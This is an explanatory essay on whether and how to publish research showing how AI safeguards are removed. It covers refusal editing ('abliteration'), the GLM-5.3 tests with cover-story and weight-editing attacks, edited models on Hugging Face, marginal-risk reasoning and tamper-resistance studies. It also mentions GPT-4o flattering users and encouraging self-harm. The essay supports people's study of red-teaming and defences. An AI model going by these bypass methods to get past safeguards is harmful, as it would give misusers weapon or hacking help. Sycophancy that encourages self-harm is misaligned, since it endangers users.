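# Publication norms for research that shows how to remove AI model safeguards

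## What model safeguards are and what research on removing them publishes

Large language models produce text, computer code and, increasingly, sequences of actions on a computer in response to users' requests. Some users ask for things the developer does not want to supply, such as instructions for making a weapon or a working attack on somebody else's network. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with such a request. Safeguard-removal research shows how to disable or bypass these measures, and researchers publish most of it openly. Cryptographers, who design and break ciphers, were in a somewhat similar position in the 1970s, when parts of the US government began trying to restrict what they published. Officials tried several kinds of restriction over the following decades, with very uneven results.

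Several AI companies added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The argument for releasing such a model depends partly on its safeguards working.

### How models come to refuse

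A model gains most of its knowledge in a long first phase of training on a very large body of text. Later, in post-training, developers teach it to refuse some requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on sample requests paired with the answers the developer wants, including refusals. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds to the samples a chain of reasoning that justifies the decision to help or decline. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request and shifts the model towards the better one.

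Nguyen and colleagues applied all three methods to three small open-weight models and looked for three properties: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that a developer can correct with small, targeted edits. No method produced all three properties, and they caution against treating current post-training as a reliable defence. The models had only eight or nine billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training sets), so the result may not apply to the largest systems.

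Post-training of this kind mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge, not the knowledge itself, so someone who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach the model anything. Developers can try to address this by leaving dangerous material out of the first phase of training, but the evidence on whether that works is mixed. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which such filtering sharply reduced what models knew about biological risks, and another in which it didn't work. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where the knowledge attackers need is closely intertwined with what defenders need.

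Other safeguards sit outside the model. Developers screen requests and answers with filters, monitor accounts for signs of misuse, and can ban users.

### Who can repair a flaw

How many of a model's safeguards stay in place depends on where it runs. Users can reach a hosted model only through its developer's servers, whereas anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model.

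The developer of a hosted model keeps control of it after release. If somebody finds a way past the safeguards, the developer can change the model or its filters for every user at once, or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, a hosted OpenAI model. After an update in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. It could have stopped distributing the weights, but it had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

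With open weights, whoever runs the model also decides whether to run the filters outside it. Without those filters, the remaining safeguard is the refusal training inside the weights, which people can remove cheaply by altering the weights, even on a very large model. Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most hope to make this laborious.

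The distinction between hosted and open-weight models is not absolute. Certain prompts get past the safeguards of both, and some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the developer's servers. Researchers have used this service to weaken safeguards, but a developer can restrict or close it once it learns of the problem. When a paper exposes a flaw in a hosted model, the developer therefore has a chance to fix it before others exploit it. The same paper about an open-weight model can help the developer improve the next release, but the developer cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

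This matters more because open-weight models are not far behind hosted ones. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well at hacking as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

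### The case of GLM-5.3

In August 2026 the Chinese laboratory Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2 that it had trained specifically to find security flaws in software. The company considered the model so capable at this that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is built into the weights that people download.

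On 29 September Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its own tests of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined both what the model could do and how well its safeguards held. To measure its abilities, they had it try to turn known bugs in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript into complete, working attacks. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, according to the technology blogger Vonk (2026) in *Open weights, no brakes*. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. On a second test, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks, Mythos Preview in 6% and the earlier GLM-5.2 in none.

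Fasano and colleagues tried three simple techniques against GLM-5.3's safeguards in a simulated setting, with 50 runs per variant. The model complied in 64% of runs when they gave it a false cover story, in 92% with another technique, and in every run after they altered its weights to remove its restrictions. They add that these attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. According to Vonk, however, only the cover story directly tested both models' refusals. Anthropic hosts Claude and does not give users the kinds of access that the other two techniques need, so those could not be attempted, regardless of how well Claude was trained.

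The figure of full compliance also needs some care. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, writes that the altered model complied with all harmful requests in a separate set of tests, and this is right for the simulated runs. On another set of clearly harmful requests, Vonk reports, the altered model still refused between 2% and 12%, down from over 90% before the change. Its performance on science questions did not drop. (The 12% success rate against browser bugs comes from a different test again, and it measures skill, not willingness.)

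Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it keeps its own weights closed and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. But others reached similar conclusions about the model's abilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, about four months behind the best American models. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The evidence that its safeguards are weak comes mainly from Anthropic, but modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, so outsiders evidently did not find the safeguards hard to remove.

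Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find several unknown bugs in a popular browser and reported them to the browser's maintainer, who can send users a fix. Nobody can send a fix to the downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues grant that the same capabilities can help people who defend systems, which was Z.ai's argument for releasing the weights.

### The parts of a publication

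Publishing a way to remove safeguards can mean releasing any of the following, in a paper or in the files that come with it. They are listed in rough order of how directly a reader could use them.

1. The finding that a safeguard fails, perhaps with a success rate. The reader learns that a weakness exists and how serious it is, and has to work out the rest.
2. The method, in words or equations. A competent engineer can rebuild it from the description, with some effort and some failed attempts.
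3. Code that carries out the method. This saves the rebuilding, though the reader may still have to adapt the code to the model at hand.
4. Test prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers need a stock of harmful requests to measure how often a model refuses, and they often keep what it produced.
5. A ready-made tool, which people can use without understanding the method.
6. An edited model, meaning a copy of an open-weight model whose weights somebody has already changed so that it no longer refuses. The user only has to run it.

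Test prompts and outputs don't fit this order well. A list of harmful questions reveals little unless the wording itself defeats the safeguard. An accurate answer to one of those questions can be dangerous whether or not the reader has access to a model.

All six kinds are in circulation. In 2024 the researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues published a paper that traced refusal to a small part of a model's internals, and Stokel-Walker credits that work with helping to lay the scientific foundations for current removal methods. At least one developer offers a ready-made tool, and public sites host thousands of edited models. One publication can include several kinds. Nguyen and colleagues, who were studying how to make refusal more robust, released their code and models and warned readers that the paper contains harmful prompts.

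In the GLM-5.3 study, Anthropic's team used about 2,200 hours of processor time, or roughly $4,400, to remove the model's restrictions. The team estimated that people who had done it before would need closer to 600 hours, or $1,200. Experience would therefore have saved even this group of specialists about $3,200 in computing costs. A published method or working code presumably gives a newcomer part of that saving, and probably saves a less skilled group much more in time and failed attempts. Anyone who downloads an already edited model pays nothing for removal, but they still have to run the model, and GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware.

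### Cryptography becomes a public subject

Until the mid-1970s, governments held most knowledge of cryptography. In the United States, the holder was largely the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the US government. Then university researchers began publishing. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, in which each person publishes one key and keeps another private, so that two people who have never met can exchange secret messages. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman turned the idea into a working cipher. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers $p$ and $q$ to get $n$, and publishes $n$ with an exponent $e$. The sender turns a message $m$ into $c = m^e \bmod n$. The receiver recovers it as $m = c^d \bmod n$, where $d$ is a private exponent that is easy to compute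 for someone who knows $p$ and $q$. An eavesdropper who could factor $n$ could also compute $d$, so the cipher relies on factoring being too hard when $n$ is large. The method can be public because only $d$ has to stay secret.

Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, lists three worries the NSA had about such work. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the agency would have difficulty breaking, they might notice weaknesses in the ciphers they already used, and published knowledge might endanger American codes. Those codes stay in service for a long time. Some of the equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing codes to last through 2030. Wallerstein also notes that too much secrecy could itself harm national security, because American business was coming to depend on electronic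 communication and needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage.

The dispute became public in 1977, when the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) scheduled a symposium with several important papers on cryptography. A member named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn that the speakers and the institute might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. He gave only his home address but was later found to work for the NSA. The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Faculty advisers presented some of the graduate students' papers so that their universities would back them legally, and the government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative. Even in 1982, the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer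 than 100 papers a year.

Most of what these researchers published helped people build protections. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's paper, for example, described a way to keep messages private, which mainly hurt an agency that wanted to read them. Safeguard-removal research produces a way past a safeguard, and it improves safety only if a developer uses the result to build a better one. The closest match among the NSA's worries is the second, that publication would expose weaknesses in ciphers already in use. But the NSA feared that foreign governments would repair those weaknesses, whereas the concern with safeguard removal is that people will exploit them.

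## What researchers release, what they withhold and the reasons they give

Papers on safeguard removal often carry a short ethics statement explaining why the researchers think publication is acceptable and what they have withheld. Some of the reasoning in current statements goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which traced refusal to a small part of a model's internals. The researchers conceded that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing the safeguards of open-weight models. They did not think it substantially changed the risk of releasing these models, since people already knew how to remove safeguards by retraining. They also considered the risk of misuse fairly low with 2024 models, but warned that it could soon become significant.

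This is the marginal-risk argument. The removal papers use it to argue that a publication is acceptable if it adds little to what attackers can already do. People use the same test to decide whether a developer should release a model's weights. In the January 2025 edition of their safety report, Bengio and colleagues described a broad consensus that the risk of such a release should be measured against existing alternatives, such as hosted models or other technologies.

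Two years later Arditi sounded less certain. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told the publication Transformer in November 2026, for Stokel-Walker's article on whether Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, should host edited models. His comment was about these models, a narrower question than whether he should have published the 2024 paper, but most of the disagreement among researchers is about them too.

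### The 2024 argument in later papers

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, repeats the argument almost word for word, but omits "marginally" and "substantially". Winninger states that everyone knows retraining can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and that the new method, although more efficient, does not alter the risk of releasing models openly. Arditi and colleagues admitted a small increase in risk and denied a large one, whereas Winninger denies any change. That is harder to defend, because a more efficient method presumably helps somebody. Winninger also omits the warning about more capable models, though it mattered more in 2026 than it had in 2024.

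Winninger still compares the new method with retraining, as Arditi's 2024 paper did. Other papers now count Arditi's method among the things attackers can already do, which leaves them less to justify. *From Latents to Wires* (2026), which presents a way to remove a chosen behaviour from a model, cites retraining and the kind of edit Arditi's group described as evidence that such removal was already practical. The paper is meant to improve understanding of which components produce a behaviour, and its ethics statement acknowledges that the same procedure could remove a safety behaviour. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), a study of the model GLM-5.3-Flash, likewise begins its defence by noting that the 2024 method and code were already public.

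*How Fragile* is more open than most papers about how it could help attackers. Its authors accept that their engineering details make the attack easier to reproduce, though they don't reduce the computing or data it needs, and they write that the paper is "not cost-neutral for an attacker". They think defenders gain more. They found a blind spot that would make an attack fail and would also make a safety audit of the model miss most of the relevant weights without reporting an error. They also found that some refusals survived every edit they tried, which defenders might be able to build on, although the authors do not know what makes these refusals resistant.

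Another group of authors prioritised publication in 2026 because the flaw they had found was in weights that people had already downloaded. They wanted work on defences to start quickly and thought that keeping the weakness obscure would give no lasting protection. That reasoning makes sense for the downloaded copies, which nobody can repair, but it may be incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar hosted models. The developers of those hosted models could act on a private warning.

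### What authors hold back

A paper that teaches attackers little can still save them work, depending on what is released with it. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) publish their findings and methodology but "not model weights", and plan to release code and datasets later. Readers who want an edited model therefore have to make one. Once the code is out, this will be only a modest obstacle for a competent engineer, but withholding the weights will still stop people who can only download and run a finished model.

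*How Fragile* leaves in place an edited version of GLM-5.3-Flash that was already public under the same licence as the original. It withholds the code, the prompts used to prepare the edit, and the fitted components, which are the values computed for this particular model. The authors reason that the edited version is one specific model, whereas the code is a general tool that would work on any model of the same type.

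There are two problems with this. First, the account that hosts the edited model belongs to OrcaRouter, whose research programme produced the paper, so the organisation had itself helped create the baseline that makes the paper's added risk look small. Second, the authors write that the text contains everything an independent implementation needs. Withholding the code therefore means some extra engineering work for an attacker but doesn't prevent the attack. The authors acknowledge that other researchers must do the same work to check the results.

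*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a release decision. (Practitioners use "abliteration" to mean editing refusal out of a model's weights.) Young made 46 edited models from ten original ones and put 36 of them online without restriction. Young's reasons for releasing them go beyond marginal risk. Other researchers can repeat the measurements on the same weights, whereas rebuilding a model from its stored settings does not always reproduce it exactly. Developers of defences also get fixed models to test against.

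Young treated the other ten models differently:

- Five are versions of Google's Gemma-2-27B, and Young withheld them because Google's policy forbids attempts to circumvent safety filters and may therefore forbid sharing them. Edited versions by other people were already on Hugging Face.
- Five are versions of OLMo-2-32B, the only one of the ten originals for which Young found no edited version by anybody else. Users must log in and share their contact details to get these, but approval is automatic. Young says plainly that this records access and does not limit who can obtain the weights.

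So Young withheld some models because of their licence, even though the marginal-risk argument would have supported releasing them, and released models that the argument did not cover with access controls that let everyone in. Young followed the licence carefully, but a licence is a poor guide to danger because it depends on what the original developer chose to permit. The developers of most of the other models had chosen the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits redistribution. Young added use restrictions to the Apache-licensed models and notes that a licence "is not a technical control".

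Like Young, Russinovich (2026) starts from the fact that ways to remove safeguards are already public, but comes to the opposite decision. *Fool's Gold* presents a defence that makes an open-weight model give false answers once somebody has stripped its safeguards. Russinovich publishes the training method and ways to detect and measure its effects, but no models without safeguards. Young argues that releasing another edited model may do little harm if attackers can already make their own. Researchers can often make their own too, however, so the release may also do little good. Whether to release the model depends on how much other researchers need the exact weights, and Young at least gives a reason why they might.

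Authors are more cautious about harmful outputs. Young keeps models' responses to harmful prompts private and releases only labels marking each one as a refusal or not. Russinovich stores generated text under access controls and prints only redacted excerpts, even though the decoy answers are meant to fail. A procedure that fails can still be dangerous, and 8.8% of the 1,408 decoy answers written for the study counted as potentially increasing the hazard. *From Latents to Wires* limits the problem by testing refusals only on sexual fiction about consenting adults. This keeps dangerous instructions out of the paper's outputs, but it does not restrict what a reader could do with the method.

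| Part | Released | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Method, in words | All the papers above | None |
| Code and fitted components | Arditi and colleagues (code); Young (code and settings); Hadetskyi and colleagues (code, announced for later) | *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (both) |
| Test prompts | Young (from public sets); Hadetskyi and colleagues (datasets, announced for later) | *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (those used to prepare the edit) |
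| Harmful outputs | *From Latents to Wires* (adult fiction, images partly masked); Russinovich (redacted excerpts) | Young; Russinovich (the rest) |
| Edited models | Young (36 openly, five behind an automatic gate); *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (public before the paper) | Young (five); Hadetskyi and colleagues; Russinovich |

Researchers disagree mostly about whether to release code and edited models. An edited model takes the least skill to use. Code takes more, but someone who can run it can apply it to many models, including some that don't exist yet.

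### One paper and a whole field

The marginal-risk argument can be very strong for a single paper. If anyone can already download a version of a model that complies with nearly every request, a second such version gives an attacker almost nothing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to new open-weight models, arguing that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

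This argument holds only if an equivalent is already public, which someone has to check. According to the *Framework*, most current evaluations of open-weight models still don't make this comparison systematically. Young comes closer than most, having tested public edited versions of five of the ten original models. For four more, Young found edited versions on Hugging Face but did not measure how often they still refused, and so claims only that comparable models are available, not that they work equally well. For the tenth model, OLMo-2-32B, there was no public edited version to compare. Young's own versions are now online, so the next researcher who edits that model can truthfully say that an equivalent is already public.

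This is the weakness of the argument when a whole field relies on it. Each paper takes the one before it as its baseline, so nobody is responsible for the total. Suppose that $N_0$ people both want to misuse a model and are able to remove its safeguards, and that each new paper increases their number by a fraction $g$. After $k$ papers the number is

$$N_k = N_0(1+g)^k.$$

With $g = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, it is $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ times as large as at the start. Each author could correctly say that their own paper added only 10%, even though the ten together added about 160%. These figures are only illustrative. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, have advised researchers to judge a publication decision as a rule for the whole field, which would lead them to consider the combined effect.

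The result depends heavily on $g$. If each paper adds 1% instead of 10%, ten papers add only about 10% in all, yet an author could reasonably call either a 1% or a 10% increase marginal. The formula also assumes that every paper brings in new people. Ten papers that all help the same specialists would leave the number unchanged, whereas one easy tool might increase it more than all ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack either the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Papers and tools can make up only for missing skill, which limits how far the number can rise.

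WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing the safeguards of open-weight models used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become much more accessible. It reports over 6,000 edited models on Hugging Face, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker, who included models under a few other labels, puts the July 2026 number at more than 6,500.

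A tenfold rise in edited models doesn't mean that ten times as many people are misusing them. One person can upload many, as Young did, and there are more open-weight models to edit than in 2024. Hobbyists and the developers of ready-made tools have also contributed, so papers don't account for the whole rise. Still, it is hard to conclude from these figures that removing safeguards has become only marginally easier since 2024, even if each contribution was small.

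Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing edited models to everyone is different. The marginal-risk argument works better for determined criminals, who lose little if a paper never appears, than for people who would misuse a model if it were easy but would not spend weeks learning how.

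Even if a removal method brings in the same number of misusers in 2026 as it would have in 2024, it adds more risk, because each of them could do more harm with the more capable models now available. The 2024 paper allowed for this when it described the risk as low for the models of its day. An author who reuses its conclusion now would have to show that the risk is still low with a model like GLM-5.3, which can turn some known browser bugs into working attacks.

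### The release of the weights

The authors' best reply is that the decisive step comes before their papers, when the developer releases the weights and gives up control of the model. If enough retraining can undo any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues think, a developer should assume before the release that somebody will remove the refusals, and decide whether the model is safe enough without them. A later paper on removal would then add little to a risk the developer had already accepted.

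*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that OpenAI assessed how well gpt-oss-120b resisted tampering before releasing it in August 2025. On a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model, and other leading open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI concluded in its report that the release could add new biological capabilities, but released the weights anyway. That decision did far more to determine what a misuser could obtain than another paper on removing refusals from gpt-oss-120b would.

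The reply also gives researchers a positive reason to publish. A developer may release a model because it believes that refusal training will hold, and evidence that the training fails could change its mind. It is unclear how often this happens. Z.ai counted training to reject malicious tasks among its safeguards for GLM-5.3, two years after Arditi's paper showed how fragile such training could be. Casper and colleagues write that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for their most advanced open-weight models, and that some major developers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith safety tests.

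The reply also doesn't apply to models that have already been released. A developer may have released a model because removing its safeguards took considerable expertise at the time. If a paper then publishes an easy method that works on that model, the risk rises and the developer can't take the model back. The developer may deserve most of the blame for relying on a weak safeguard, but the paper has still added to the risk.

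The reply is a much stronger defense of publishing papers than of releasing edited models. Releasing weights is the decisive step because it gives people the model itself and nobody can reverse it. Both reasons also apply to edited models, since a researcher who uploads one gives people a model without the refusals and can't recall the copies.

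## When publication helps defenders more than attackers

The marginal-risk argument covers only what attackers gain from a publication. A paper could help attackers considerably and still reduce harm if defenders gained more from it. This often happens in computer security, because a browser maker, for example, can usually fix a flaw soon after learning of it.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that the arguments for publishing software flaws also hold for AI research. They were writing after a dispute about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. Both sides borrowed from computer security. OpenAI called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security researchers' term for warning a software maker before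 telling the public. Some other groups published similar models in full, arguing that attackers would build their own anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe set out the factors that determine whether publication helps defenders more than attackers.

### Who gains from a publication

How much a publication helps attackers depends on counterfactual possession, the extent to which they would have had the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. It also depends on whether they can apply what they read. Some papers contain nearly everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a large investment in equipment and further knowledge.

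These factors imply that publication most helps people who can use a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". An intelligence agency with its own AI researchers is above the zone because it could probably find the result alone, and someone who cannot follow the paper is below it. The size of the zone depends on what the researchers release. An original insight helps even very capable people who were close to finding it, whereas code mainly helps those who couldn't have written it from the description. An edited model extends the zone to anyone who can download and run it.

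Defending a publication by pointing to the most capable attackers is misleading, because they gain the least from it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers to consider all potential wrongdoers together.

They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. That may well be true, but every group in the field can say it. If two groups have the same result and each publishes because the other is about to, the result becomes public even though both could have held it back. This is why they advise judging each decision as a rule for the whole field, and why they exclude the marginal-risk argument too.

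Leaving other researchers' work out of a harm estimate is easier to accept when that work is unpublished. Once a method is public, attackers have it, and a researcher who ignored this would overestimate the harm of describing it again. A researcher can take into account what is already public without also considering what competitors might publish next year.

A warning also adds little if defenders already knew about the problem. If they did not, the benefit depends on how many people start working on a fix, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. For software flaws, programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Its author knew of no simple and complete remedy except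 to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

A flaw in a hosted model is much like a software flaw because the developer can change the model for everyone. Flaws in downloaded copies of an open-weight model are harder to fix than flaws in a building's locks. The building's owner wants to keep burglars out and may pay for new locks, but someone who plans to misuse a model has no reason to install a safer version.

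Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. Safeguard removal exploits a weakness in the model, so their conclusion does not necessarily apply to it, although the factors they considered do. They also left out the benefits of open science that are unrelated to security, which could justify publishing research that slightly increases misuse.

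### How good the resulting defences must be

A simplified model, which is this reference's own and not Shevlane and Dafoe's, shows how the factors combine. Suppose that $N$ people want to misuse a model, and that each of them who is able to do so causes the same harm $h$. Without the publication a share $p_0$ of them are able, so the total harm is $N p_0 h$. With it the share rises to $p_1$, but the publication also leads to defences that avert a share $d$ of the harm, which leaves $N p_1 h (1-d)$. Publication reduces harm only if $p_1(1-d) < p_0$, or

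$$d > 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}.$$

Suppose 10% of would-be misusers can already get past a hosted model's safeguards, and a paper raises this to 12%. The threshold is $1 - 0.10/0.12$, or about 17%. If an easy-to-use tool for an open-weight model raises the share from 2% to 10%, the threshold is $1 - 0.02/0.10$, or 80%. As these invented numbers illustrate, the threshold depends on the ratio of $p_0$ to $p_1$, not on how many people end up able to misuse the model. The paper about the hosted model is much easier to justify, even though more people can misuse that model.

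If attackers would have had the knowledge without publication, $p_0$ equals $p_1$ and the threshold is zero, so any benefit to defenders is enough to favor publication. Authors who say that everyone already knows how to remove safeguards are in effect claiming that $p_0$ equals $p_1$.

The developer of the hosted model could plausibly avert more than 17% of the harm by fixing the flaw. The open-weight case is much harder because downloaded copies can't be fixed. Defences could avert 80% of the harm only if at least 80% of it would otherwise come from models released later. That is possible, since people move on to more capable models, but those models would need safeguards that work.

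Delay makes the threshold even harder to meet. If a defence averts 90% of the harm once it is in place, and misuse is spread evenly over two years, the defence must arrive within about 11 weeks to avert 80% overall. In the hosted example, it could arrive more than 19 months late and still meet the lower threshold.

The model is too strict in treating all misusers as equally dangerous, since people who need an easy tool may do less damage than those who could manage without one. If each newcomer in the open-weight example caused half as much harm as an existing misuser, the threshold would fall from 80% to 67%. The model is also easy to misuse. The term $d$ includes only defences that exist because of the publication, so an author can't count a fix that the developer would have made anyway.

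### How well defences have held up

For open-weight models, much depends on whether researchers can build safeguards that survive changes to the weights. In 2024 this seemed possible. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a training method, TAR, as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks in its tests. TAR was said to hold for up to 5,000 steps of retraining, where each step slightly adjusts the weights to fit a batch of examples. A model trained with another method, RepNoise, reportedly still refused over 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

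Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated these tests on the models the two teams had released, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In one check, they ran each attack five times with the original code and settings, but allowed random variation between runs. They could reproduce the original RepNoise result, but under two of the settings the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one, so an attacker would only have had to try a few more times. TAR failed in the same way, and other small changes to the tests also made both defences much less effective.

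Qi and colleagues accepted that the methods might still make attacks harder in some cases, but they wanted developers to make narrower claims, as safe makers do. One common rating certifies only that a safe will resist an expert with a limited set of ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes.

Both defences were built to resist retraining, but an attacker may not need to retrain. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two simple, well-known techniques against TAR and a newer defence. On three standard sets of harmful requests, the success rate rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. At the low end of that range, the defence still had some effect. Kuo and colleagues also designed an additional defence against these techniques, which cut the success rates by 10% to 20%. Their publication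 therefore did produce a defence, but its effect was well short of the 80% in the open-weight example.

Results like these are hard to compare when every team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and attack, it tried 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. Without that limit, the results would have exaggerated the danger, because some attacks made a model compliant but also much less capable. One model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

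The researchers measured harm on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Attacks could push all 21 models above 0.74. Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. One of these reached 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the same model without the defence. The TAR version did better, with a worst score 0.12 lower. But even before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model, a loss few developers would accept.

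The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* overstates how representative the 21 models were by describing them as among the most popular open-weight models. All had eight billion parameters or fewer, and they included the five defended versions and some models that had not yet had any post-training. Hossain and colleagues also ran more limited experiments on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and could alter both about as easily as the smaller ones. They did not test models the size of GLM-5.3.

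The defences did better against a weakened attack. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one of them to resist it, that defence reduced the harm score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07, though on another only to 0.41. This improvement matters less than it would if every misuser had to remove the safeguards personally, because one capable person can remove them and upload the result for weaker attackers to download. A defence for an open-weight model must therefore withstand the strongest attacker who is willing to share the modified model.

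Outside tests have repeatedly found defences to be weaker than their developers reported. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining examples, but the most that independent testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred retraining steps. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

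### Leaving the knowledge out

The most encouraging results come from models that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed biology documents that could bear on weapons. The filtered models did badly on harmless but related questions, used as a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge, and performed as well as the unfiltered models on other subjects. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

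O'Brien and colleagues then tried to retrain the filtered models on the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words), more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences withstood. The researchers point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run 10,000, so computing is not much of an obstacle. They think the text needed for retraining may be a greater one. The dataset of documents and test questions behind their experiments had cost its makers more than $200,000, and an attacker would need material that is more dangerous and harder to obtain.

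A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool. Adding a post-training defence helped, but none of the models withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. Filtering also seems to do little for safeguards that limit what a model is willing to do rather than what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, but can pick up toxic language or a readiness to comply from almost anything.

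O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtering pretraining data is probably the best example of removal research leading to a better defence. They focused on pretraining because other researchers had repeatedly shown that safeguards added later could be removed within a few hundred training steps. If developers adopt filtering, the papers that exposed this weakness deserve some of the credit for any harm filtering prevents.

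It is not clear how many developers will. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training to resist tampering, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what the model could do after tampering. Some developers may have done more than they reported. Still, a defence averts no harm unless developers use it, and for open-weight models $d$ currently looks small.

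### What is known about misuse

The other side of the calculation is also hard to estimate, because nobody has measured $p_0$ or $p_1$. A limited search of the literature found no study that links a publication on safeguard removal to later misuse. Such a study would have to count misuse before and after the publication and separate the publication's effect from that of new models and tools.

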